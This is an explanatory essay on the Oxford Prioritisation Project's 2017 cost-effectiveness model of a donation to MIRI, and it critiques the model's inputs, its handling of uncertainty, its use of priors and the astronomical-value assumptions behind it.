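# The Oxford Prioritisation Project's cost-effectiveness model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

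## The project, the grant and the decision to model MIRI

The Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built in the spring of 2017, estimates how much good a donation to MIRI would do. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks from advanced AI, and at the time it did technical research meant to make such systems safe. The Oxford Prioritisation Project (the Project) was a group of student volunteers with £10,000 to give to whichever organisation would do the most good with it. They modelled four candidates, including MIRI, and used the results to choose the recipient, the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The MIRI model combines guesses about the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or comparable permanent harm, with guesses about MIRI's chance of preventing one, to produce a figure for the good done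 per unit of money.

### A shrinking team and a smaller plan

The Project ran from January to May 2017, with Tom Sittler as director and Jacob Lagerros as secretary. The £10,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. Five months after the grant, Lagerros and Sittler frankly assessed the Project in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*.

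Lagerros and Sittler complained at the outset that effective altruists produced plenty of "considerations" and too little "weighing". A consideration is a fact or argument that ought to shift someone's view, such as that AI might be dangerous or that mosquito nets are cheap. Weighing means estimating the size of each known consideration and combining them into an overall ranking. Lagerros and Sittler hoped that having to give away £10,000 by a deadline would force the group to weigh and to publish its reasoning. Max Dalton, who advised them, wasn't sure that weighing deserved the emphasis. He argued that people mostly weigh when choosing between two good options, so the answer tends to matter less than a new consideration would. His worry is reasonable, but it is much weaker if two good options can differ a hundredfold, since people can't discover such a difference without weighing.

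The team originally planned to search every field, from global health to the risk of human extinction, and draw up a shortlist together on some principled basis. Sittler and Lagerros chose the members from an online application that asked, among other things, for an estimate of the total length of waterslides in the United States. They deliberately took on some people with little background, hoping to train them, and they overestimated what several others knew. After weeks of presentations and assigned reading, the leaders judged that only one member had come substantially closer to being able to contribute.

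Attendance fell. Some members had health or family problems, others lost interest, and by the end four of the nine had dropped out. From about the halfway point, the two leaders spent most of their effort keeping the team together. They therefore scaled back the plan by picking four organisations themselves, and the remaining team built a model of each in the last few weeks.

The smaller plan worked better than the large one had. Motivation rose, if anything, and even the less experienced members got more done once they had an explicit model of a particular organisation to work on. Lagerros and Sittler attribute this partly to strict time limits and partly to the way using a model makes arguments more specific. Two people who disagree about whether AI safety matters can argue for months, but if they have to say which input they would change, and to what, they quickly find out where they differ.

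The team settled the final inputs in a single session of about six hours. Lagerros thought it plausible that the session had done as much to guide the decision as the first few weeks of the Project combined. That speaks well of the session, but its length is a reason for caution about the numbers. Six hours over four models averages ninety minutes each, although members had no doubt done some reading beforehand, and the MIRI model needed judgements on which specialists disagree widely. The leaders called the models "extremely speculative", while also describing them as the Project's substantial intellectual contribution.

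Sittler estimated that he had spent about 500 hours of focused work and another 200 of less focused work on the Project, and that Lagerros had spent about 100. One reader of the review objected that 800 hours at the minimum wage would have earned some £6,000, which the two could have added to the grant. A former member agreed that the grant was too small for the effort, but replied that the choice of recipient still mattered, because even effective charities may differ greatly in what they achieve per pound. The leaders also had other aims, such as training researchers and finding out whether student groups could do this kind of work. Even so, Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that the Project had done slightly more harm than good, largely because of the stress it caused him and the study time he lost.

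The EA Newsletter (2017) announced the models on 2 June, and two weeks later MIRI's own *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) linked to the one about MIRI. Even so, the project's leaders believed that few people had read the models.

### What a donor wants to know

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per unit of money given. If a charity hands out something countable, a donor can count it. Research may come to nothing, so a donor has to consider its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

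An imaginary research group has a budget of £1 million and a 10% chance of finding a treatment that would save 5,000 lives. If it fails, it saves no one. The expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 500 lives, or one life per £2,000.

But a donor with £10,000 is providing marginal funding, which is money on top of what the group would receive anyway, and needs to know how much difference it would make. Suppose the group has already paid for its most promising experiments, and another £10,000 would raise its chance of success from 10% to 10.05%. The gift would then save 0.0005 × 5,000 = 2.5 lives in expectation, or one life per £4,000. The group's average is one life per £2,000, so a donor who used the average would think the gift twice as good as it is.

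The Project took the marginal view after much argument. In *Should the Oxford Prioritisation Project look for lego bricks?*, Sittler, Sietzy and Lagerros compared this view with the alternative of looking for a gap of exactly £10,000 that the grant would fill, like a missing brick in a tower. The alternative has some merit. If a charity can hire a new employee only once it has the full salary, a gift that falls just short might achieve nothing, and the size of the gap could then matter more than the quality of the charity.

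Their answer was that charities can save. Suppose an organisation has £2,000 a year to spare and wants to buy something for £10,000. Without help it waits five years. A gift of £2,000 cuts the wait to four years, and a gift of £6,000 cuts it to two, so even a gift too small to cover the purchase does some good by bringing it forward. Donors without inside knowledge of an organisation's accounts also can't tell where the gaps lie, so they have to average over all the places where gaps might be, which smooths out jumps in the expected value of a gift. Konstantin Sietzy thought that inertia inside charities might create real gaps of this kind, because managers dislike cutting back in order to save. Sittler doubted that such gaps existed in any meaningful sense. They agreed that the Project was very unlikely to find one in time.

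Sittler and colleagues treated the £10,000 grant much as they would have treated one of £5,000 or £20,000. This seems right for MIRI, which planned to spend over $2 million that year. The grant would have been well under 1% of that.

### Calculating with ranges

The example above used exact figures, but nobody knows the risk from advanced AI precisely enough to give it as a single number. The MIRI model therefore runs in Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions.

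The user types a range into Guesstimate, say 1,000 to 25,000. Guesstimate treats it as a 90% interval, meaning that the user thinks it has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and fits a probability distribution to it. For quantities that can't be negative, the distribution is often lognormal, which means that the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve and the quantity itself has a long tail of high values. Guesstimate then draws one random value from each input cell's distribution, runs the spreadsheet's formulas on those values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The mean of the results estimates the expected value, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% interval for the answer.

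With ranges in the example, the extra £10,000 raises the chance of success by 0.01 to 0.25 percentage points, and a success saves 1,000 to 25,000 lives. One draw might be 0.03 points and 12,000 lives, which gives 3.6 expected lives saved. Another might be 0.1 points and 2,000 lives, which gives 2. If both distributions are lognormal, half of the results fall below 2.5 lives, the same figure as before. The mean is higher, at about 6.5, because a few draws are high on both inputs. The 90% interval is roughly 0.25 to 24 lives.

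Sampling adds no knowledge, so if the range is a guess, the resulting mean is still based on a guess, however many decimal places it has. Guesstimate also draws each input independently unless the modeller notices that two inputs are related and links their cells by hand. If AI is unusually dangerous, for example, safety research might also be unusually hard to finish, but a model with unlinked cells for the two will pair great danger with easy research as readily as with hard research.

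### MIRI in 2017 and since

When the Project was building its model, MIRI's top priority was research on the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that its staff thought human-level general AI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, which would leave less time for this research.

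Much of that work was mathematical. MIRI called it "agent foundations", the theory of how an idealised reasoning system should think and act, and during 2017 the researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted it into four parts. Decision theory covers how such a system should choose. "Embedded world-models" covers how it can reason about a world that is larger than itself and contains it. "Robust delegation" is about handing a task to a more capable successor without losing the original goal, and "subsystem alignment" is about keeping a system's parts from working towards goals of their own. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), a second agenda, closer to the machine learning of the day, had proved less obviously tractable, and the researchers working on it had moved to other projects. MIRI also began new lines of research that relied more on programming and experiment.

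MIRI kept much of its new work private because it thought some results might speed up the arrival of general AI and so leave less time to make it safe. The policy is defensible, but it made it harder for outsiders to estimate MIRI's chances of success, since they could see only part of its work.

Even insiders found progress hard to predict. In March 2017 Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, forecast how much progress its public research would make that year, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI later graded its progress at 3 in decision theory and 2 in embedded world-models, both as Soares had forecast, but at 4 in robust delegation, where he had forecast 1. Soares was forecasting less than a year ahead, about work he knew intimately, while the Project had to guess whether MIRI would ever solve its agenda.

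MIRI's finances also changed quickly. It had planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017, and spent just under $2.1 million. It raised about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, and some 42% of this came in cryptocurrency during that year's boom. This matters for the marginal view, because a gift to an organisation that has just raised nearly three times its annual spending goes, at least at first, into reserves. MIRI itself had not expected to raise so much, and the Project's members could hardly have foreseen it in May.

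MIRI has changed its focus and grown much larger since the Project modelled it. In 2024 it moved from technical research to policy and public communication, and MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes its work since then as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of the most advanced AI and the need for a global halt to its development. Its governance team has drafted a sample international treaty for such a halt, and its writers publish news and commentary on AI every day. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, more than three times its 2017 spending, and gave a median projection of $8 million for 2026. The Project's model values a donation by the chance that MIRI solves a technical research agenda. A donor who gives to MIRI now is mostly paying for an attempt to persuade governments and voters, and would need a different model to judge it.

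## The inputs, from the risk of catastrophe to the value of a donation

The Project published its work on MIRI in May 2017 as *A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The reasoning runs along a chain. A donation pays for research, which makes MIRI a little more likely to solve its research agenda. A solution would make an AI catastrophe less likely, and avoiding a catastrophe would be worth a great deal. The good done by a donation, G, is the product of everything along the chain:

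G = (D ÷ C) × k × s × r × p × V

| Letter | Meaning | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of an AI catastrophe if MIRI's agenda stays unsolved | missing |
| r | Fraction of that risk which a solution would remove | missing |
| s | Chance that MIRI solves its agenda | mean of 18% |
| k | Proportion by which one more research career raises s | missing |
| C | Cost of a MIRI researcher over a career | $1 million to $3 million, mean about $1.8 million |
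| D | The donation | £10,000, about $13,000 at the time |
| V | Value of avoiding a catastrophe, in the common unit of welfare | missing, as is the unit's name |

This is the simplest formula that combines the inputs, but the Project's spreadsheet may divide the steps differently. Any input without a figure stays in the calculation as a letter.

### The risk, and what research could do about it

The risk p has to be the risk that remains after everyone else's safety work. Suppose the risk would be 20% if nobody did any safety research, and 5% given what universities and AI companies will do anyway. MIRI can only remove part of the 5%, so entering 20% would overestimate its effect by a factor of four. In a separate calculation, the Project put the risk of an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 5%, and that figure can stand in for p below.

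Surveys of AI researchers are the obvious outside check on p. A well-known one, AI Impacts' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, probably came out too late for the session in which the team settled its inputs. Bensinger announced it in the same June 2017 newsletter as the model.

The next input, r, covers both whether MIRI's results would make AI safer if developers used them and whether developers would use them. One reader of the model doubted that MIRI had even a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a "provably safe" framework and getting it into use before Google, Microsoft or one of the great powers built something else. Another replied that the average user of the forum was more likely than that to design safe AI personally. This is a fair objection to the one-in-a-billion figure, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 10%.

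A more useful reply was to ask whether the objection covered the case in which MIRI passes an important insight to Google, and Google then does something safer. MIRI had seven technical researchers in 2016 and described most of its work as supplying the field with ideas for others to use, so this was always the most likely way for it to have an effect. MIRI would not have to race Google, but Google would have to listen and perhaps accept worse products as a result.

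### MIRI's chance of solving its agenda

The Project entered s as a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 45. A beta distribution runs from 0 to 1, so it suits an uncertain probability. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which here is 10/55, or about 18%. The 90% interval for s runs from about 10% to 27%.

Solving the agenda is rather loosely defined. MIRI said in 2016 that it aimed to formalise and solve the problems in its technical agendas, and Soares had set what he called a very ambitious benchmark, a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that stands outside the world it acts on. A naturalised version would be part of that world, as any real computer is. The agenda was still unsolved when MIRI turned to policy in 2024, and the Project had thought that failure to solve it was the most likely outcome.

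The write-up also included an estimate of 1% a year, which the Project admitted was "pretty made up". A reader asked why it shouldn't be one in a million instead. Another answered that the model didn't use the yearly figure directly, and that one in a million would be many orders of magnitude below the rate at which researchers solve the questions they set themselves. (A 1% chance every year for twenty years does come to 18%, so the two figures may be related.)

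The sceptic checked the model, accepted the correction and then made a stronger argument. Mathematicians had needed about a century of intense effort to settle the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. MIRI's problems looked even harder, and a small team was working on them outside academia. The sceptic compared them to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and gave a team like MIRI's about a one-in-a-million chance of solving it first.

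Both sides overstate their case. The ordinary success rate for research is too generous for MIRI, which picked its questions because it thought the answers would matter, whereas researchers usually pick questions they expect to be able to answer. But a figure of one in a million requires extreme confidence, which conflicts with the same person's argument that the matter is uncertain. The Poincaré conjecture is also an awkward example, since Grigori Perelman proved it largely alone.

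The sceptic also distrusted the distribution's skew and would have started from a symmetric one. But every symmetric beta distribution has a mean of 50%, so this change would nearly triple MIRI's chance of success in the model. Someone who thinks that chance is one in a million needs a distribution far more skewed than the Project's.

A stronger objection to the shape is that it's too narrow. Someone who began with no idea of the odds and then saw nine of 53 comparable research agendas succeed would end up with exactly this distribution, but nobody had that much evidence. The curve also gives only about a one in six billion chance that the right figure for s is below 1%, though plenty of well-informed people in 2017 would have put it there.

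### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Whether 18% is reasonable depends a good deal on the quality of MIRI's research, which outsiders had examined closely a year earlier. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, found MIRI hard to judge, so it organised a review of five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI had chosen as noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safer AI.

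The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clearest exception was a conference paper on a computer system that reasons about proofs. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

That is hard to reconcile with nearly a one-in-five chance of solving a whole set of deep problems. But Open Philanthropy had asked for a sample weighted towards newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next recruit would add. The review may therefore be unfair to MIRI as a whole but still be a fairly good guide to k, since a donation pays for the next recruit.

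MIRI had predicted that, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Soares (2016) nonetheless called the reviews "a very valuable record" in his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. MIRI's staff conceded that one of the proofs had taken less than a week, but argued that the difficult part had been finding the right question. This may well be true, as it often is in mathematics, but it leaves a donor with very little evidence, because only people who already know the problem well can tell a good question from a bad one.

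The review is also relevant to r. The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The value of r depends on when advanced AI arrives, and p probably does too. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If it arrives early, the risk is 20% and MIRI's theory removes none of it. If it arrives late, the risk is 4% and the theory removes 10% of it. The average reduction is then 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk (12%) by the average fraction removed (5%) gives 0.6 points, which is three times too high. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, proposed a model of AI safety spending that would treat such scenarios separately.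 The group expected theoretical work to matter more if human-level AI was distant, and direct work on safety to be preferable if it was near.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It thought its own verdict might be wrong, partly because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had considered these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Several of its other reasons for the grant had little to do with solving MIRI's research agenda. MIRI had been early in explaining why it is hard to give an AI system the right goals, and had drawn capable people into the field. Open Philanthropy also saw a possible harm, because MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject.

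The formula omits all of these effects and counts only the good MIRI would do by solving its agenda. A donor who finds the effects convincing could set s much lower than the Project did and still think MIRI worth funding. Open Philanthropy's next evaluation, after the Project had ended, was more favourable.

### What a donation buys

The Project measured a donation by the share of a research career it would fund. It estimated that a MIRI researcher costs $1 million to $3 million over a career, using a lognormal distribution with a mean of about $1.8 million. At the mean, £10,000 would fund about 0.7% of a career.

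MIRI's own plans provide a check on the $1.8 million figure. In 2016 it had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million, and it hoped to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers on $3 million to $4 million. That is a little over $200,000 a year for each extra researcher, including support staff and office space. Open Philanthropy expected $1.5 million a year to pay for four to six more researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each. At these rates, $1.8 million buys about five to nine years of work. Someone might plausibly spend that long at MIRI, but if "career" means a whole working life, $1.8 million is several times too low and the donation buys proportionally less.

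The formula also treats extra money as extra research, and MIRI's fundraiser in autumn 2016 suggests that this was about right when the Project was deciding. MIRI's basic target was $750,000. It raised $589,248 from 251 donors, and gifts in November and December made up the difference. It still described itself as fairly short of funds, and said that donations in December and January would have an especially large effect on its hiring plans. However, MIRI had said that beyond $1.25 million in that fundraiser, more money would do little to change its plans for 2017. If its budget reached $3 million to $4 million with two years of reserves, it meant to put any surplus into prizes for solving open problems.

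The remaining input, k, is how much difference one more career makes. The Oxford Prioritisation Project could build on an online calculator that the Global Priorities Project released in 2015. Owen Cotton-Barratt devised its method, which gives the chance that one person who joins the AI safety field will avert an existential catastrophe. The user enters the total risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that will happen anyway; the size of the safety field when such systems arrive; and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the field would avert.

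With a risk of 10%, a field of 1,000 people and a share of 5%, doubling the field would cut the risk by half a percentage point. That gives each of the 1,000 extra people an average chance of one in 200,000 of averting the catastrophe. The makers suggested comparing the result with one in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people share the influence over humanity's future, so someone whose chance is much lower than one in ten billion can probably find a better use for their influence.

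One user objected that early researchers matter more than later ones, because some problems have to be solved in order and extra people can't speed that up. One of the calculator's makers agreed that it left this out, but guessed that the error was less than tenfold.

The effect of a donation is the effect of a career multiplied by the fraction of a career that the donation pays for, and the Project's career cost is needed to calculate that fraction. Cotton-Barratt also advised the Project, although Lagerros and Sittler put his help at less than five hours. It is unclear whether they took the method from him. The MIRI model differs from the calculator in more than the added cost, because it includes the chance that one organisation solves its own agenda. The calculator has no such input and treats all safety researchers alike.

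### The value of avoiding a catastrophe

The Project expressed the results for all four organisations in a common unit of welfare so that it could compare, for example, avoiding a catastrophe with preventing an illness next year. It included the welfare of future generations, and the expected size of the far-future population was one of the inputs.

Counting future people makes an enormous difference to the estimated loss from a catastrophe. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, with an average of about 32 years left to live, so a catastrophe that killed them all would have destroyed roughly 240 billion years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. According to one reader, even the Project's upper bound was about ten orders of magnitude below Bostrom's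 most conservative figure, which made the uncertainty in every other input look "extremely trivial in comparison".

Somebody answered that humanity might be very unlikely to colonise the Supercluster. The reader replied that even a one-in-a-million chance wouldn't be low enough to offset the larger population. A population ten billion times larger, with a one-in-a-million chance of existing, still raises the expected value ten-thousandfold. The reader wanted the Project to allow at least a 0.1% chance of more than 10^50 years of human life, which would add 10^47 years to V.

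The multiplication seems sound, but its result is hard to use. V multiplies the value of every charity that tries to prevent extinction, so a larger V doesn't help to choose between two of them. When MIRI is compared with a charity whose benefits come soon, V determines which one ranks higher, almost regardless of how good MIRI's research is. With V at 10^47, MIRI would rank higher even if its chance of success were one in a trillion.

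### The calculation

With the known figures in place, the donation pays for 13,000 ÷ 1,800,000 = 0.0072 of a career, and multiplying by the 18% chance of success gives 0.0013. So:

G ≈ 0.0013 × k × r × p × V

That leaves four unknowns, but the separate calculation that used the 5% risk provides a benchmark for the result. The Project calculated how much £10,000 would have to reduce the risk of extinction to do as much good as the same sum given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Counting only lives saved, the answer was 4 × 10^-8 per cent, or four chances in ten billion, which is equivalent to saving three lives given the world population at the time.

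If p is 5%, the donation reduces the risk by 0.0013 × 0.05 × k × r, or 0.000065 × k × r. For this reduction to reach four in ten billion, k × r needs to be only about six in a million. If solving the agenda removed just 1% of the risk, one more research career would have to raise MIRI's chance of success from 18% to about 18.01%.

With the sceptic's one in a million in place of 18%, k × r would have to be about 1.1. Even if a solution removed the risk entirely, one extra career would have to more than double MIRI's chance of finding one, which is not credible for a team that already had seven researchers. So for donors who count only people alive today, the choice between MIRI and mosquito nets could depend on the argument about the Poincaré conjecture. MIRI is more cost-effective than the nets on either figure for donors who accept anywhere near 10^47 years of future life.

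## What the wide ranges do to the answer

The calculation above used single figures, but the Project's spreadsheet gave its result as a range. Although the mean, median and 90% interval of that result are missing, the inputs show how far apart the mean and median could be, and why the gap matters to a donor.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

If an input is equally likely to be ten times a donor's best guess or a tenth of it, its average is about five times the best guess. Multiplying two such inputs gives four equally likely results: 100, 1, 1 and 0.01 times the product of the best guesses. The median is 1, but the mean is about 25. Each further input of this kind multiplies the mean by about five and leaves the middle of the distribution where it was.

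For a lognormal input, the percentage gap between the mean and the median depends only on the ratio of the top of the 90% interval to the bottom. If σ is the natural logarithm of that ratio, divided by 3.29, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). The Project's range for the cost of a research career, $1 million to $3 million, has a median of $1.73 million and a mean of $1.83 million, which is 6% higher. The gap is even smaller for MIRI's chance of solving its agenda.

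*Making better estimates with scarce information* advises anyone who wants an expected value to enter means rather than medians, but even means give a slightly wrong answer when a formula divides by an uncertain quantity. Dividing the donation by the mean cost gives 0.71% of a career, while averaging the result over the whole range of costs gives 0.79%. This error hardly matters because the range of costs is narrow.

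Much wider intervals can put the mean far above the median. For example, an invented lognormal input with a 90% interval from 1 to 10,000 has a median of 100 and a mean of about 5,000. Only 8% of draws exceed the mean. About 88% of the mean comes from draws above 10,000, outside the range that the estimator considered. The estimator chose only the two ends of the interval, so that 88% share results from assuming a lognormal shape.

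Raising the top of that interval from 10,000 to 100,000 roughly triples the median but raises the mean 29-fold. People who are guessing could easily pick either number. Random sampling adds further uncertainty. With 5,000 draws, the standard error would be about 70% of the mean, so two runs of the same spreadsheet could give quite different answers.

### Ranking by the mean

The input with the widest range in the MIRI model was probably the size of the future. One reader of the Project's final decision said the model put about 10^17 person-years in the far future, and could find no justification for this number. It equals about 400,000 times the total number of years that everyone alive in 2017 had left to live.

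The reader asked what would happen if the right figure were 10^11 or 10^50. At 10^11, the value of MIRI's work falls by a factor of a million. The reader recommended a sensitivity analysis (changing one input at a time to see how much the answer changes), then splitting any input that matters too much into smaller ones that are easier to judge.

Even a small chance of 10^17 person-years can determine a donor's estimate. Someone who is 99% sure that the future holds 10^11 person-years, and gives the other 1% to 10^17, has a mean of 10^15. A donor who ranks charities by the mean would therefore value MIRI's work ten thousand times more highly than if they used 10^11.

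One response is to use medians, as the charity evaluator GiveWell did in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* because distributions with very fat tails gave unrealistically high means. But medians are a poor way to judge research. The imaginary research group with a 10% chance of finding a treatment saves a median of zero lives, so a donor who ranked by medians would never fund it, however many lives a success would save. The mean is the right measure here, but a donor has almost no evidence about the part of the distribution that determines it.

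Some donors also want to avoid a high chance of achieving nothing, and for them even a correct mean would make MIRI look too attractive. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that small amounts of risk aversion can change results dramatically, usually in favour of global health and animal welfare.

### Whose ranges?

It is unclear how the Project combined its members' figures into one distribution, and the method can matter as much as the figures. Suppose one member gives MIRI an 18% chance of success and another gives it one in a million. The ordinary average is 9%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 0.04%, more than 200 times lower. The ordinary average makes sense for a donor who thinks the two members are equally likely to be right, but the result depends mostly on the higher estimate.

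The members' views were not independent either. Lagerros and Sittler found that people deferred too much to authority, including to Sittler's current ranking of the candidates. Members also preferred to keep researching the areas they already knew and were reluctant to argue about other members' areas. If several people rely on the same person's guess, averaging their answers does little to correct it.

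### Adjusting towards a prior

A prior is what someone believes before seeing an estimate. Anyone who has looked at many charities has some idea of how much good they usually do, and can reasonably doubt a rough calculation that one of them does a million times more. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) made this argument against donors who multiply rough guesses together and act on the product.

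One of its examples compares a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging 5 stars, to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary average reviews of 3.66 stars each to every beer's real ones. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant would give the new one a score of 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

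A charity has no count of reviews, so GiveWell proposed weighting the prior and the estimate by how certain each is. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted figure is the average of their means, weighted by the inverse of each variance (the square of the standard deviation). Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a calculation gives 10. If the calculation's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted figure is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the adjusted figure is about 0.1, barely above the prior's mean.

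This adjustment can give a more extravagant claim a lower value. If someone claims a value of X, and the error is as large as X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. GiveWell used this to answer "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if refused. With the adjustment, naming a larger number makes the threat less persuasive, whereas a donor who takes expected values literally has to pay because the stranger can always name a larger number.

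GiveWell also worried that charities would have no reason to be open about their results if donors rewarded the highest estimate, however weak its basis. This worry seems relevant to MIRI, which was beginning to keep much of its research private.

The mathematics depends heavily on the prior being a bell curve. One critic pointed out that this can't be right if some past interventions have been 100 times as effective as the charity at the 90th percentile. With a bell curve centred on zero, such an intervention would lie 128 standard deviations out, and the chance of even one existing would be far below one in 10^100. The critic also objected that a prior narrow enough to rule out enormous effects implies far too much confidence about the physical world, including about how many people could ever live.

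A lognormal prior reduces large estimates less. Suppose a typical charity scores 1, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and a calculation gives MIRI a score of a million, with an error of a factor of 100. In powers of ten, the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The weighted average is 1.2, so MIRI's adjusted score is about 16, which is far below a million but still well above the typical charity's score. An estimate of a trillion with the same error would fall to about 250, so a larger estimate still leads to a higher adjusted score.

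GiveWell said it was unclear whether the prior should be based on similar charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and that nobody had the averages for any of them. It thought donors could rarely make the adjustment by explicit calculation, and said it trusted its intuitions more than its formal framework. Thrasymachus (2014) was more hopeful, and in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* offered a geometric method for estimating how far to adjust a figure towards the average.

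The Project seems to have made some adjustment of this kind. One reader of its final decision understood it to mean that MIRI missed first place because the Project had a strong prior against any organisation doing so much good, and MIRI's estimate was too uncertain to shift it. A former member, commenting on Lagerros and Sittler's review, said the four organisations' results were within about two orders of magnitude of each other, which fits this account. That is a narrow spread if one of the inputs was a future of 10^17 person-years, although very low figures for MIRI's influence could also explain it.

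The same reader found the adjustment implausible because a strong prior would let someone who gives to a good health charity carry on as before after learning how many people might live in the future. The reader thought that this person ought to suspect there were better places to give.

The reader is right that the possible size of the future is a reason to change the prior, because it is evidence about how much good any charity could do. It is much weaker evidence about whether MIRI in particular can affect that future. It would be better to apply the sceptical prior to MIRI's chance of making a difference, where research organisations have some track record, and to treat the size of the future separately.

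### What the ranges leave out

Separate ranges can't show that two inputs move together, and it is unclear whether the Project linked any of its inputs. If advanced AI arrives early, the risk is probably higher and there is less time for research. An extra researcher would also matter more in that case if research has diminishing returns, because fewer people would already have worked on the problem. A model that draws the risk and the researcher's effect independently would then undervalue the donation. If early AI also makes MIRI's theory less useful, as Open Philanthropy's advisers expected, that would have the opposite effect.

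These links can have a large effect. If two lognormal inputs each have a 90% interval spanning a factor of 100, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of their product is about 2.7 times what independent sampling gives. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the mean by the same factor.

Wider ranges also don't correct a formula that has the wrong structure. GiveWell distinguishes "sequence thinking", which follows a series of steps to a conclusion, from "cluster thinking", which looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs what each implies. The Project's model uses a sequence, which has the advantage of making its assumptions easy to see. But one wrong step can ruin the answer, and the model has no second line of reasoning to check the result against.

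The link between avoiding an AI catastrophe and gaining the whole future is a good example. Rethink Priorities concluded in *Causes and uncertainty* that preventing extinction has astronomical value only under a few select assumptions about risk and population. If humanity survives AI but faces a 1% chance of extinction from other causes every century, it can expect to last about 10,000 years. With ten billion people alive throughout, that comes to 10^14 person-years, a thousandth of the figure the reader found in the Project's model.

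In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built this limit into an estimate of the value of a career in AI safety research. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation of extinction from something other than AI, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Under these assumptions, about 90 billion people are at stake. At 70 years each, they would live about 6 trillion years in total, or about 1/16,000 of 10^17.

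The student was deciding between safety research and starting a business to earn money for charity, and so used single, deliberately cautious figures instead of ranges. The student assumed that the risk of an AI catastrophe was 0.75%, that each doubling of research would remove 5% of that risk, and that the career would last only 3.6 years before general AI arrived. Even with these figures, the student estimated that the research career would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to highly effective health charities.

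A commenter replied that the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm. In the commenter's view, much past research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Another thought it very hard for work on AI to have no effect either way, because even worthless research distracts people from better work. Cautious figures give a lower bound on the work's value only if the work does good.

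The student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the research cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, so the correction lowers the answer by only a fifth. The first commenter thought that adjusting inputs mattered less than having a theory of why earlier safety work had done harm and how to avoid doing more. This seems right, since the 10% is only another guess, and someone with such a theory could choose safer projects.

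In the *Rethink Priorities cross cause cost effectiveness model*, a project randomly succeeds, fails or does harm in each simulation, which gives it a positive, zero or negative value. According to a participant in the 2026 discussion, the model's default settings for a small project on AI misalignment are a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. The project therefore does good in about 2.5% of simulations and harm in about 1.1%. Both ends of the 90% interval are zero, and the mean depends entirely on the 3.6% of simulations in which the project has an effect.

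The Project entered MIRI's chance of success as a probability, so a draw of 18% counts as 18% of a success. If the model instead simulated either success or failure in each draw, about 82% of the draws would be zero. The mean would stay the same, but the median would be zero, and a donor could easily see that the money would most likely achieve nothing.

The Project's model may be unable to represent harm done by MIRI. Its distributions for MIRI's chance of success and for the cost of a career can't go below zero, and if the other inputs can't either, no draw can produce a negative result. The complaint about commercial AI applies less to MIRI than to most organisations, because the commenter who made it preferred theoretical work, which was most of what MIRI did in 2017. But MIRI itself feared that some of its results might speed up general AI, and Open Philanthropy feared that MIRI's manner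 put researchers off the subject.

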